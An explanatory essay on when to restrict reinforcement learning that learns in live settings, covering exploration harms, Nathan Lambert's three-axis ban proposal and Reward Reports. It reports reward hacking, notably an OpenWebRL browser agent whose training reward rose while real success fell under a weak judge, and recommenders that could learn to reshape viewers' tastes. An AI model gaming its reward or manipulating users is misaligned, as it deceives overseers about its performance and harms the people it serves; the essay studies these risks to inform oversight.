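# When to restrict reinforcement learning that learns in real-world settings

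## What it means to learn by trial and error in a live setting

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts so that actions that scored well become more likely. The system is not given the correct answers. Researchers have used RL to beat champions at board games and to steer balloons in the stratosphere, and companies use it to match drivers with passengers, complete programmers' code and recommend videos.

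A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes. In a live setting, those mistakes can affect people such as a viewer, a patient, another trader or the owner of a machine, whereas in a game or a simulator they use up computing time. Researchers disagree about when this is acceptable and whether the law should forbid some uses outright, and the disagreement depends on a few technical terms.

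### A video app that learns what to show

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains the vocabulary with an imaginary video app. A clip plays when the user opens the app, and another follows when the user finishes it or swipes it away. The part of the app that picks clips is the agent, and what it acts on, chiefly the user, is the environment. Picking a clip is an action. The state is whatever one would need to know to predict what happens next. The app cannot observe a viewer's mood, so it relies on a partial record of the state, the clips watched and skipped. The reward is a number the agent receives after the action, here the time spent watching. The policy is the rule that maps the viewing record to the next clip. The dynamics are the way the environment changes in response to actions.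 For example, a viewer who has just watched five cookery clips may want a sixth or may be tired of them.

A designer could write the policy by hand, for instance as a rule that always shows a recent clip on the topic the user most often watches to the end. This rule bores people and never tries topics they haven't seen. With RL, the designer chooses only the reward and the general form of the policy, and the system learns the rest by trial and error. The choice of reward matters a lot because watch time is a proxy for what people want from the app.

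An RL agent usually maximises a sum of future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey of RL on and around people, that the agent in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) decisions ahead. At γ = 0.9 the app plans over about 10 clips, and at 0.99 over about 100. At γ = 0 the app gains nothing by changing a viewer's tastes, but when the next hundred clips count, it earns reward from any change in the viewer that makes later clips run longer. Gilbert and colleagues similarly point out that contextual bandits, simpler methods that treat every decision as a one-off, can still pursue a badly chosen reward but cannot plan to manipulate someone over a long period.

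Exploration means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Its opposite, exploitation, means taking the action that looks best so far. The simplest way to mix the two is called ε-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random in a fixed share ε of decisions and otherwise exploits. More refined methods direct exploration towards the options the agent knows least about.

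### Two meanings of "online"

In language model training, "online" learning need not involve the outside world. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares training regimes that differ in *s*, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the practice answers. Training is online when *s* = 1, so that the newest version always writes the answers, and offline when *s* = ∞, so that the original version writes them all beforehand. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4%, offline training raised that to 53.7%, and refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9%, about as good as refreshing every time. A program checked the mathematics and a separate model graded the open-ended answers, with no live users involved.

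These experiments needed on-policy data, meaning data that the current version of the system produces itself, whether in a simulator or elsewhere. The kind of online RL that matters for regulation is narrower because the policy must change in response to its own actions in the real setting, either at once or in frequent batches. Evidence that on-policy data improves a model is therefore not evidence that the model has to experiment on the public.

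Some projects are online in both senses. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate a browser on real websites. They first trained it on 412 demonstrations from a larger model. The model then made repeated attempts at each task, using 13 actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. A second model used the answer, the record of actions and the screenshots to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Each update made the steps of an attempt more likely if it scored above the average of its group of five attempts, and less likely if it scored below. The updated model then made the next attempts on the websites. Over about 2,200 tasks and 54,000 attempts, the average success rate on three tests rose from 52.0% after the demonstrations to 68.4%.

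Most earlier work of this type used simulated sites or private copies. Live pages change, show pop-ups and block bots, and Yang and colleagues traced 51 of the 100 failed attempts they inspected to such obstacles. They also found reward hacking, which means getting high reward without achieving what the designer intended. When a weaker model was the judge, the training reward rose but real success fell well short of it.

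Yet the training posed little risk to the outside world. The tasks came from a research collection and no customer was waiting for the result, so the main effect of a failed attempt was a little extra traffic on someone else's server. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that load and limited the rate of their requests. They worry more about agents that make purchases and fill in forms, where errors compound over many steps. The same algorithm would pose more risk if it ran on users' own shopping accounts.

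### From logged data to continuous updating

One can rank the ways of training an RL system by how far they expose the world to experiments.

Offline RL is at the low end of live trial and error because it learns from logged data and takes no new actions while it learns. Recommender systems still usually learn in a similar way. According to *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), what users do after a model's release is ordinarily not used for further learning. The usual offline RL methods also keep the new policy close to actions already in the logs, so there are few surprises when it is first deployed.

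The next approach is simulation, in which the agent explores freely in a model of the world and its operator then freezes the policy and releases it. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo after training this way. The game is itself a simulator, so little could go wrong in the transfer. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, note that policies from simulation often fail on physical robots because friction, mass and wear are difficult to model exactly. The agent does not experiment in the real world during training, but the finished policy may include actions that nobody has ever tried there.

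With periodic retraining, a model learns from its use in the real world. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which a developer releases a model to users, collects records of what happened, trains the model on them centrally, and releases the improved version to collect more. Each new version learns from its predecessor's experience, but a person can inspect it before release. In *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, a post on his blog Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert uses "offline RL" loosely enough to include this arrangement, describing offline RL as updating "occasionally rather than consistently".

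At the top of the scale, the policy changes all the time. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that updates how it matches drivers and riders using outcomes as they arrive. Behdin and colleagues report that the code editor Cursor repeats a cycle of release, data collection and update every one and a half to two hours. This differs from periodic retraining in degree, and the more often a policy is updated, the less time anyone has to examine it before it acts on people.

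### Three kinds of feedback

A live system affects its surroundings in more ways than by exposing them to experiments. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, and a thermostat illustrates each.

In control feedback, a system constantly adjusts its behaviour according to a fixed rule. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and reads the temperature again. The video app does this even with a frozen policy, such as when a user skips two football clips and it shows them something else.

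Behavioural feedback changes the rule a system uses to act. A smart thermostat evaluates how steady it has kept the room and alters how quickly it fires the furnace. The app uses watch times to update its policy. This makes responsibility hard to assign. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible for what a person sees if they start watching violent extremist clips and the system learns to offer more of them. The system can learn this without the designer writing such a rule or the user asking for one.

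Exo-feedback is change that a deployed system causes in the wider domain but does not represent in its model. Smart thermostats in enough homes may shift people's idea of a comfortable house or the electrical load of a town, and a thermostat that models one room represents neither effect. With the video app, creators notice what gets recommended and switch to making clips that feature outrage and conspiracy, so after a year the app is choosing from a different set of clips.

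Offline RL removes behavioural feedback during learning but leaves the other two kinds of feedback in place. Once the operator releases a policy trained on logs, it reacts to users, and creators react to it. Gilbert and colleagues expect such a policy to be less prone to reward hacking, because it cannot search for loopholes, but more vulnerable to drift, because it keeps acting on what it learned from data that its own effects have helped make outdated. They add that exo-feedback and behavioural feedback also arise when a company retrains an ordinary prediction model on fresh data. A rule that applied only to products labelled "reinforcement learning" would miss those cases.

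### What exploration costs

Suppose the video app makes 2 million decisions a day and 5% of them are exploratory, which amounts to 100,000 experiments a day. If 1 in 1,000 does harm, say by showing a clip about self-harm to someone in distress, exploration causes 100 harms a day, or 36,500 a year. These figures are invented, but in general the expected number of harms from exploration is the number of decisions times the exploratory share times the chance that an experiment does harm.

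The harm due to exploration is the total minus what would have happened anyway. If ordinary recommendations do harm once in 10,000 times, the same 100,000 decisions would have produced 10 harms without any exploring, so exploration adds 90. Cutting the exploratory share to 1% reduces the total, before this subtraction, to 20 a day, but slows learning. With 10,000 clips to try out, 5% exploration gives each clip ten trials a day and 1% gives it two. Even ten trials are far too few to find the dangerous clips, because at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing any harm in ten showings is about 1%.

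Real systems differ widely in how much they explore. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a Google recommender that used 1% to 2% of traffic to try out fresh videos. Satisfied engagement fell by 0.16% and 0.19% in those slots, a loss its designers judged well worthwhile. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, also from Google, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary comparison tests understate the benefits of exploring, because a richer stock of videos helps only later. However, both papers measure the loss in engagement, which can miss harm to people whose attention an experiment holds.

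On TikTok the exploratory share may be much larger. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) estimates that the feed exploits known interests in only 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos. The rest may not all be deliberate experiments, since TikTok can show someone a clip for other reasons, such as its popularity. A later check, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), found signs that the feed explores at first and switches to strong exploitation after about a thousand videos. If so, the experiments mostly involve new users, about whom the system has the least data.

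If the app learns from logs instead, the 100,000 daily experiments stop, and so do the 100 harms they cause. But two other problems arise. The first is thin evidence, since logs are informative largely because of past exploration. A standard way to estimate how a new policy would do, which Gazi and colleagues describe, weights each logged reward by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. If the old app showed a certain clip to 1 in 1,000 viewers of some type and the new one would show it to all of them, each logged viewing gets a weight of 1,000, and the estimate depends on a few people. If the old app never showed them the clip, the method can't estimate the effect of showing it.

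The other drawback of training on logs is that an undetected mistake can affect every decision. Exploration touches 5% of decisions, whereas a log-trained policy governs all 2 million a day from its release. If the policy raises the rate of harm by just 1 in 20,000, it again causes 100 harms a day until someone notices and replaces it. However, the operator can examine a fixed policy before release, which isn't possible with experiments a live system has yet to choose. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how good the logs are, how quickly conditions change, and whether harms can be put right.

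Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Clarifying RL* that society should probably ban online RL wherever the dynamics are too hard to model, the effects reach too far beyond the system, or existing regulation is too limited. Others would have regulators look at the design, the agent's capability, or the safeguards around it. They disagree about which of these uses the law should forbid, limit, or leave alone, and what test it should use to decide.

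## The case for restricting by domain, using three criteria

Lambert proposes sorting uses of RL by the domain in which the system acts. The same algorithm could balance the load on a power grid or choose people's news stories. He wants the law to treat these two uses differently because engineers can predict how a grid will respond to an action far better than anyone can predict how a crowd of readers will.

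Lambert set out the idea in two short blog posts while at the University of California, Berkeley, where he discussed these questions in a reading group. *Constructing Axes*, which he called a "first pass", dates from autumn 2020. It mentions the election season, and Interconnects' *Sitemap* (2020) places it just before a post on California's vote that November in favour of Uber and Lyft. Interconnects published *Clarifying RL* on 19 February 2021.

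### What the three criteria measure

Each criterion is an axis that runs from safe to extreme. The modelling axis concerns how well engineers can predict the dynamics. On Interconnects, Lambert uses the power grid as an example of a well-understood system. Engineers know Maxwell's equations, which govern electricity and magnetism, so they can work out which actions would cut the power and remove them from the agent's options. This makes learning slightly harder, but the agent cannot cause those blackouts by exploring. His example of a poorly understood system is medicine, where nobody knows the body's biology as well, so a designer does not know which treatments to remove.

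Closedness is the extent to which the designer's model includes everything that matters. Automated trading looks simple, with profit as the reward and buying and selling as the actions, but it affects the bank accounts of people who never trade. Lambert saw no way to draw a boundary around such an environment. He said the existing limits on trading programs came from past mistakes, including a flash crash (a sudden collapse in prices), and he expected more crashes.

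Lambert worried most about social media on this criterion, because a news feed affects people besides the user who reads it. He had given part of the reasoning a few months earlier in *Recommendations are a game*, on Interconnects. Platforms first rewarded their recommenders for clicks, which encouraged clickbait, and then for time spent on a page. Neither measure covered effects on other people, though each user's behaviour influenced what others saw. Lambert doubted that any single company could write down an objective for the whole network.

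The regulation axis measures how far rules and settled norms already constrain the domain. Medicine rates well on it because clinical trials compare a new treatment with the current standard of care. Lambert wanted to apply the same test to RL, so that a data-driven system could replace a human process only if individual patients did no worse. Being cheaper or easier to access than a doctor would not excuse worse results. This condition is debatable, since some patients have no doctor to compare the computer with.

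Social media is at the other end of the regulation axis, where both the platform and its users are relatively free to do as they like. Lambert favoured a new agency, a "Data and Algorithms Administration", though he noted that bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration developed by patching over earlier errors. His next post, Interconnects' *The Collingridge Dilemma and Current Policy on Robots*, explains why it is difficult to prevent such errors in advance. The dilemma, from a 1980 book by David Collingridge, is that people cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. Laws can also come too early. Some US states' rules for wheeled delivery robots, for example, did not cover Spot, a legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

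### How the example domains compare

Lambert rated transport on all three criteria and placed power systems in the middle on regulation. The table marks these four ratings as his. The others are inferred from his descriptions, and "extreme" means the end of an axis where he wanted restrictions.

| Domain | Ability to model the dynamics | Closedness of the abstraction | Existing regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
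| Transport | Safe (his own) | Moderate (his own) | Safe (his own) |
| Power grid | Safe (inferred) | Safe (inferred), but worse if the axis measures scale of damage | Moderate (his own) |
| Medical treatment | Extreme (inferred) | Too little said to infer a rating | Safe (inferred) |
| Automated trading | Extreme (inferred) | Extreme (inferred) | Moderate to extreme (inferred) |
| Social media | Extreme (inferred) | Extreme (inferred) | Extreme (inferred) |

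The regulation entry for trading is the least certain. Lambert mentioned constraints that followed past failures but predicted little new regulation "unless something truly breaks". The modelling entry for social media rests on a remark in *Clarifying RL* that people and their networks are always changing, while RL methods normally assume that the environment's behaviour stays the same.

The transport ratings show why it is hard to rate a whole domain. Lambert called transport safe to model because routing is essentially finding a path through a graph, a network of points and links. He called it safe on regulation because cars already have many rules to follow. The first reason applies to a navigation app and the second to a vehicle. The dynamics of a car that learns to steer among cyclists are much harder to model than those of a route planner, so the route planner's rating would not apply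 to the car.

He gives a moderate rating for closedness because the road system is large. A fleet of autonomous cars might fill normally quiet roads and make them unusable for pedestrians, and the cars' rewards may not account for this effect. When many systems learn at the same time, each one also changes the conditions the others learn from.

Medicine covers an even wider range. Lambert was fairly comfortable with a system that searches logged data for new drug combinations, but less comfortable with deploying computer doctors early. A regulator could avoid this problem by rating each application, such as "adjusting insulin doses on a hospital ward", rather than medicine as a whole.

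### From more oversight to a ban

In 2020, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that regulation should require "additional oversight or better data-practices" for a system in the extreme region of any one axis. He did not want to prohibit the study of RL at these extremes. He also suggested limiting some areas to offline RL, to slow the loop between the system's actions and its learning.

By February 2021, he had moved from recommending extra oversight to saying a ban was likely warranted. In *Clarifying RL* on Interconnects, he wrote that society should "likely ban using RL in an online setting" if any one axis is too extreme, and he spoke of drawing red lines around applications that are not worth the risk. In both versions, one extreme rating was enough to trigger a response.

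The two positions are partly compatible, because the 2020 post was about study and the later one was about use. A law could let researchers study a trading agent in simulation and still forbid it to learn in a real market. But online RL blurs the line between study and use, because using the system is also an experiment.

*Clarifying RL* also gives more reason for caution than its predecessor. Lambert argued that designers should assume every reward function is a slightly wrong version of what they want, and every RL problem a slightly wrong model of reality. The system may still perform well, but it is hard to prove a strict limit on how badly it can behave. He did not expect researchers to draw the red lines themselves, because academics find it harder to publish a paper that advises against risky research than one that reports the harm afterwards.

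### One extreme rating, or all three together

A rule that any one axis can trigger gives different results from one that weighs all three together. Suppose a safe rating scores 0, a moderate rating 1 and an extreme rating 2. A system that learns drug doses on a hospital ward might score 2 for modelling, 0 for regulation, and 0 for closedness because its effects stay mostly with the patient. A fleet of pavement delivery robots might score 1 on each axis. The robots would have the higher total, although only the dosing system has an extreme rating.

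Under Lambert's later rule, the dosing system faces a ban because it has an extreme rating, but the robots don't face one. If a regulator instead added up the scores and banned anything that reached 3, the robots would be banned with a total of 3, and the dosing system would be allowed with a total of 2.

The better rule depends on whether a good rating on one axis can make up for a bad rating on another. Modelling and closedness mostly cannot make up for each other, because they protect against different harms. For example, a perfect model of how orders move prices on an exchange does not protect a pensioner whose savings lie outside the model. A trigger that needs only one extreme rating therefore makes sense for these two axes.

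Regulation works differently because a capable regulator can partly make up for poor knowledge. Doctors may test drugs whose effects nobody can fully predict, but they must follow rules about who can take part and when the trial must stop. Lambert himself presented medicine as an example for RL to follow, which is hard to reconcile with banning online RL there solely because biology is difficult to model.

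Limited regulation is also a weak reason for a ban when the other two ratings are good. If a robot learns to rearrange shelves at night in an empty warehouse, and its owner pays for anything it breaks, the public gains little from banning it until a legislature writes rules for warehouse robots.

Lambert summed up the three axes in two questions, "how much do we know?" and "is not knowing risky?". These questions suggest another rule, in which ignorance is a reason to restrict RL only when it is dangerous. This reading fits his own example, in which he was content for a smart fridge to use RL but wary of applying it to the food distribution system. A strict reading of the one-axis rule could ban the fridge, because a household's eating habits are hard to model and few laws address what a fridge may learn. The rule based on his two questions would permit it, because the worst likely result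 is some spoiled food.

A ban imposed because too little is known could also keep researchers from learning more. Lambert described a chicken-and-egg problem in which a system needs data to solve its task, but the data are risky or expensive to collect. Home robots, for example, are likely to perform poorly until they are regularly used in homes. Logged data and simulation can supply only some of the missing data, so a ban on online RL would slow progress on modelling without stopping it.

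### What the axes leave unclear

Lambert did not say how inaccurate a model must be, or how many effects it must leave out, before an application becomes "too extreme". On the regulation axis, he only implied that his worry was too few rules. The ban also needs a definition of "online", because a company that retrains its model every night could claim to use offline RL in Lambert's loose sense.

The closedness axis has a deeper problem because it measures two things. In the list of axes on Interconnects, it concerns whether the model is closed. Lambert's explanation, however, contrasts a data centre that costs more to run with a power grid failure, and concludes that the axis is about the scale of potential damage. The two measures can conflict. Lambert described the grid as closed, which makes it safe by the first measure, but a mistake there could black out a city. A music app that shapes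 taste across a group of friends has an open abstraction but can do little damage.

A later post, Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, makes the first reading harder to use. Lambert calls a system open if it interacts with the world in ways that may not affect its performance measure. He points out that any effect left out of the reward has a weight of zero, so the agent may cause a large unscored change for a small gain in something that is scored. He describes RL's boundary as "inherently completely open" because the agent can act on the world. If that is true of every RL system, the one-axis rule bans them all, including the grid controller he had praised. Closedness can separate applications only if it is a matter of degree, measured by how much of the likely harm falls outside the model.

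The three criteria leave out two considerations, the first of which is consent. A fitness app that experiments on volunteers and one that experiments on unsuspecting customers would receive the same three ratings, though most people would object more to the second. Lambert did not make consent a criterion, though it mattered to him. He found it troubling that companies would explore users' "inner workings" and wrote in his post on recommenders that he did not want such algorithms applied to him.

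The second criterion is whether a mistake can be reversed. A fatal drug dose cannot be undone, while a bad song recommendation is over in three minutes. Speed also matters, because an operator can undo or contain a mistake only if there is time to notice it. Lambert observed in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that physical machines move slowly compared with computers, while an agent that acts on bank accounts or email gets feedback as fast as a server can reply.

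### How the proposal could be repaired

The simplest fix is to split closedness into two criteria: how much of the likely harm the model leaves out, and how large that harm could be. A developer could support its claim on the first criterion by listing everyone the system affects and showing which effects the reward or a hard limit covers.

The threshold for modelling could come from the application's safety margin. Suppose a power line fails at 110% of its rated load and the controller never plans to exceed 100%. A simulator whose predictions are off by at most 2% of the rated load is then accurate enough, but one that can be off by 15% is not. A single accuracy standard for every domain would be too strict for fridges and too lax for drug doses. The test also has to cover actions the system has not yet taken, since those are the ones it will explore.

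The regulation criterion would be more useful if it measured what a regulator can do. An agency with the power to inspect a learning system and switch it off protects people more than a large number of rules written for another technology. The legged delivery robot is an example of a new machine that falls outside its domain's existing rules.

Consent and reversibility could then help to judge whether ignorance is risky. Online RL would face restrictions when its effects are poorly understood and the possible harm is large, irreversible or likely to fall on people who have not agreed to it. The form of the restriction would depend on the strength of the regulator. The learning fridge would face no restrictions. The dosing system would need close supervision, which is available in medicine. A news feed that learns from millions of people would have to stay offline until a regulator could supervise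 it. The grid controller could run with fail-safes because engineers understand its dynamics.

This version has drawbacks. Requiring consent does little for bystanders, because a pedestrian cannot opt out of a street where cars are learning. A rule with several conditions also gives companies more to argue about. A regulator that must prove both ignorance and danger before acting may act too late, which is a reason to keep Lambert's cruder trigger in the few domains where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

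### The four axes of 2021

Lambert and three colleagues proposed a second set of axes in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021): value, optimisation, consensus and failure. They used these to compare how researchers in three fields think about society. AI safety, as the paper describes it, tries to keep capable systems aligned with human values. Fair machine learning tries to prevent unjust treatment by automated decisions. Human-in-the-loop autonomy designs robots and other physical systems that work around people.

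Value concerns what a field regards as a good system. Optimisation concerns how well the designer's formulation of the problem matches the real dynamics, and which dynamics it leaves out. Consensus concerns how people reach agreement about risk and who takes part. Failure concerns what happens when the design proves inadequate. Dean and colleagues divide failure into robustness (how likely the system is to fail) and resiliency (whether it can fail safely).

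They illustrate the axes with consumer drones. A researcher in human-in-the-loop autonomy draws a boundary around the drone and the people near it, calculates every state the drone could reach, and designs the controller to prevent collisions. Official certification then determines which guarantees the drone needs. This approach handles crashes well but leaves out how constant drone surveillance affects a neighbourhood. Fair machine learning researchers would examine surveillance and biased image recognition, and might reject some uses outright. AI safety researchers would try to forecast, before release, what swarms of more capable drones might do.

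The optimisation axis keeps much of the earlier proposal by combining the modelling and closedness criteria. Maxwell's equations appear again, as an example of dynamics that a designer has to accept as fixed. Existing regulation no longer has its own axis. It is now covered under consensus, through certification, and under optimisation, because law and custom can put some dynamics beyond the designer's control.

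The 2021 paper also supplies part of what the blog posts lacked. Its criterion of resiliency is close to reversibility, though a system can shut down safely after it has already done permanent harm. Asking who takes part in decisions about risk includes affected people as a group, which is weaker than requiring each person's consent.

But the ratings and the proposed ban are gone. A regulator could use the four axes to question a drone company thoroughly and still not know whether to grant the licence. The closest Dean and colleagues come to a red line is an idea from fair machine learning, where researchers may judge a use unfit if correcting the system does harm or if the system cannot be corrected properly. They mention facial recognition as a use that people have considered refusing on these grounds. The same test suits online RL particularly well, because a system that learns from its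 own actions corrects itself by trying things on the people around it.

By 2022 Lambert had shifted his emphasis to documentation. In Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, he summarised a white paper he had written with Gilbert and others. Its main recommendation was that designers of any real-world RL system document what the system optimises and keep that record up to date.

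## The case for documenting and reviewing design choices

The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues focuses on how a system is designed rather than the domain where it is used. They argue that the main risks of RL arise when designers specify the task, before the system has done anything. A regulator can check an ordinary prediction model by its outputs, for instance by testing whether it treats loan applicants fairly. With RL, somebody has to decide what good traffic is before a fleet of self-driving cars can learn to drive well. Gilbert and colleagues, including Lambert, who had suggested a ban a year earlier, want designers to write such decisions down and let outsiders examine them.

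The white paper proposes using the documents to help decide whether a system needs explicit regulation, and what kind. It does not recommend a ban, arguing that there is more to lose than to gain from one. For example, RL could make a power grid more efficient, and a city could pass the savings on to poorer residents as cheaper electricity.

### Four design choices and their risks

The horizon is how far ahead the agent plans, and it determines which dynamics the agent can take into account. Suppose a car is learning to avoid obstacles and approaches a stop sign at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). If it plans only 15 metres ahead, it must brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, near the limit of what tyres can manage on a dry road. Braking that hard wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively, which may leave the road less safe. If the car plans 60 metres ahead, it needs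 only a quarter of that braking. With a horizon of several miles, it may learn to drive far below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a congested junction, which can provoke road rage and accidents. The speeds and distances are invented, but Gilbert and colleagues describe both failures.

They call the risk of a badly chosen horizon "inappropriate flow", in which information passes between roles that people had kept apart. For instance, a video recommender with a longer horizon can learn what keeps creators, as well as viewers, on the platform, and so begin to manage the relationship between the two groups. Lambert adds on Interconnects that an agent can shift burdens onto others, depending on the horizon.

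Choosing a reward brings the risk of reward hacking. An agent that earns reward for getting closer to the exit of a maze may learn to go around the maze instead of through it. Designers can look for such problems by removing one part of the reward at a time and watching how the behaviour changes. Several workable rewards may still remain, reflecting different ideas of the task. Gilbert and colleagues compare designing a dishwasher with teaching a child to wash dishes. People rearrange the kitchen around a dishwasher, but a child learns to use the kitchen as it is.

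Designers also prune information, limiting what the agent observes or does so that it learns faster. A car at a four-way stop might track only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' gaze and drivers' hand signals. The white paper links this to regulatory capture, which usually means an agency serving the industry it oversees. Once such cars dominate the roads, authorities have a reason to adapt streets and rules to what the cars can sense. Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, suggested that developers work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate".

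The fourth choice is to train several agents together. The risk is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once others adapt to it. Learning agents can adapt to each other before a regulator can intervene. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars of market value. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to compare such a system with more conventional methods, show that its losses cannot spread, and describe the simulations they tested it in.

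Much of the evidence for these risks is by analogy. Neither the flash crash nor the white paper's other main example of system failure, a 2016 blackout in South Australia, is a documented case of RL. The paper's example of pruning, Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Pairing each choice with one risk is also too simple. An agent that cannot see pedestrians may also exploit its reward at their expense, so the four choices are more useful as a checklist than as an explanation of what causes each risk.

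Even so, these design choices are another reason not to rate whole domains. The horizon and the pruning help determine how closed a system's abstraction is, so two cars on the same street can deserve different ratings.

### What goes into a Reward Report

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the white paper's idea into a template with six sections:

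- **System details** name the operator and the dates during which the reward is in force.
- **Optimisation intent** explains the goal and why a learning system suits it better than a hand-written rule. It lists what the reward contains, what the operator monitors without rewarding it, and any known reward hacking.
- **Institutional interface** covers whose job the system takes over, whom else it affects and how they can contest its decisions.
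- **Implementation** describes the reward, data and algorithm, and the dynamics the designer left out.
- **Evaluation** gives the test results and discusses how well they predict behaviour in real use.
- **System maintenance** sets a timetable for reviews, lists events that should trigger an early one, and keeps a changelog.

The changelog is the main difference from earlier formats such as model cards and datasheets, which describe a trained model or a data set at one point in time. The white paper recommends that designers also record the alternatives they rejected, so that a reviewer can see what else was possible.

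### A worked example on a California freeway

One sample report concerns a freeway exit in Oakland. Project Flow is a real research platform for traffic control, but the deployment and its history are hypothetical. A central controller recommends lanes and acceleration to connected cars in order to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Its reward at each moment is

r = v\* − |v\* − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

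where v\* is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, v is the actual speed of the traffic, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between connected car i and the vehicle in front. A collision ends the simulation, so the controller loses all later reward. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two cars follow at gaps of 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 19.94.

A reviewer can see from this formula that the penalty for a gap half a second too short is only 0.05, the same as for traffic moving 0.05 metres per second too slowly. The formula also has no term for vehicle type or for the streets beyond the exit.

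The changelog starts in October 2020, when the system exists only in simulation. On 1 January 2021 the state transport department, Caltrans, puts it on the road and agrees to meet officials from Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. By February the controller is performing worse than the simulation predicted. The engineers conclude that the 500-metre stretch they modelled is too short for typical traffic patterns to develop, so they extend it to 800 metres and retrain the controller.

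On 1 April Caltrans reports that the controller is holding back diesel vehicles. The officials begin to measure diesel traffic but do not change the controller, because accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased. In May they note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit and again change nothing. On 12 June the two cities call an emergency meeting because diesel vehicles are now driving through residential areas around Emeryville, a neighbouring city, and residents are complaining of noise and air pollution. The officials use the earlier entries to identify the cause and set up a task force.

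Without the record, officials might have struggled to connect traffic in Emeryville with a controller on the freeway. But the fault had existed since the first version, and 72 days passed between the first note about it and the emergency meeting. Emeryville had no representative at the regular meetings. One of the two proposed remedies is an ordinance limiting diesel vehicles on Emeryville's residential streets, which would change the city's rules to suit the controller. The white paper calls this regulatory capture and warns against it.

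Another sample report covers a real product, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from users. Gilbert and colleagues, who wrote the report with help from Meta's team, found no published timetable for retraining and no stated event that would prompt a review. They also listed who could veto the bot's public operation as an open question. Because they worked outside Meta, they could identify these gaps but had to leave it to the company to fill them. Users flagged only about 1% of replies as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical or incorrect, so the bot may have been worse than its feedback suggested.

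### What the proposal takes from existing law

The white paper draws on three branches of American law for ways to use these documents. Antitrust law supplies the rule of reason, under which courts weigh a business practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Suppose a self-driving fleet grows so large that its design determines who can use a road. If the company had recorded the alternatives it rejected, a regulator could ask whether one of them would have kept the road open to more people. This approach is of little use against a dangerous system without market power, such as a drug-dosing program in one hospital.

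Gilbert and colleagues take the idea of foreseeability from liability law. Under negligence rules, a company is at fault if it acted irresponsibly when it could have foreseen and prevented harm. A company can more easily claim that it foresaw nothing if its product keeps learning after release. Written predictions weaken that defence and help to divide the blame. If a fleet learns to exploit the traffic lights in a residential area, the reports could show whether the designers failed to document the behaviour, the city ignored a warning, or the fleet's managers hid one.

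The same feature discourages honesty, because a company that describes a danger creates evidence against itself, so its lawyers may prefer a vague report. A law requiring documentation would therefore need to penalize evasive or missing entries, as well as the harm that follows.

Administrative law requires public agencies to give reasons for important decisions. The white paper connects it with interoperability, the ability of different organisations' information systems to work together. It gives the example of a hypothetical private RL system that advises a government on which businesses to close during an epidemic. The officials do not understand the technical choices, and the vendor lacks the officials' expertise. A Reward Report would record which public functions the vendor had taken over and on what terms. The legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, whom the white paper cites,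 go further and propose that courts hold such systems to the constitutional limits that bind the state.

### Why reviewing individual decisions is not enough

One reason to review a system's design is that nobody can review every decision it makes. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) note in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most AI then in use supported identifiable decisions by people such as doctors and stockbrokers, so a person could check each one. A system that manages a building's energy may make so many small adjustments that nobody can usefully review them, even afterwards. If it also keeps learning, its behaviour may change faster than its overseers can follow.

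Designers can add limits, such as a rule that switches the system off and alerts a person when a reading passes a threshold. Whittlestone and colleagues ask whether such limits are enough, or whether society should wait for better oversight before deploying these systems. They argue fairly firmly that, in high-stakes domains, testing and verification must improve substantially before systems that keep learning can be safe to deploy. This position is closer to Lambert's ban than to the white paper, although the restriction would end once testing and verification were good enough.

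They also point out that better simulation would reduce the need for risky experiments in public, but companies could then develop capable agents in private, and the public would see fewer warning signs before release. That strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure, even for systems that never explore in the real world.

### Effects that appear only after release

A document written before release cannot describe effects that nobody has foreseen, as Gilbert and colleagues accept. They consider exo-feedback unavoidable in practice and call it unrealistic to set out every possible specification in advance. The first version of a Reward Report is better understood as a set of predictions. When the freeway controller did not perform as predicted, engineers learned that their model contained an error.

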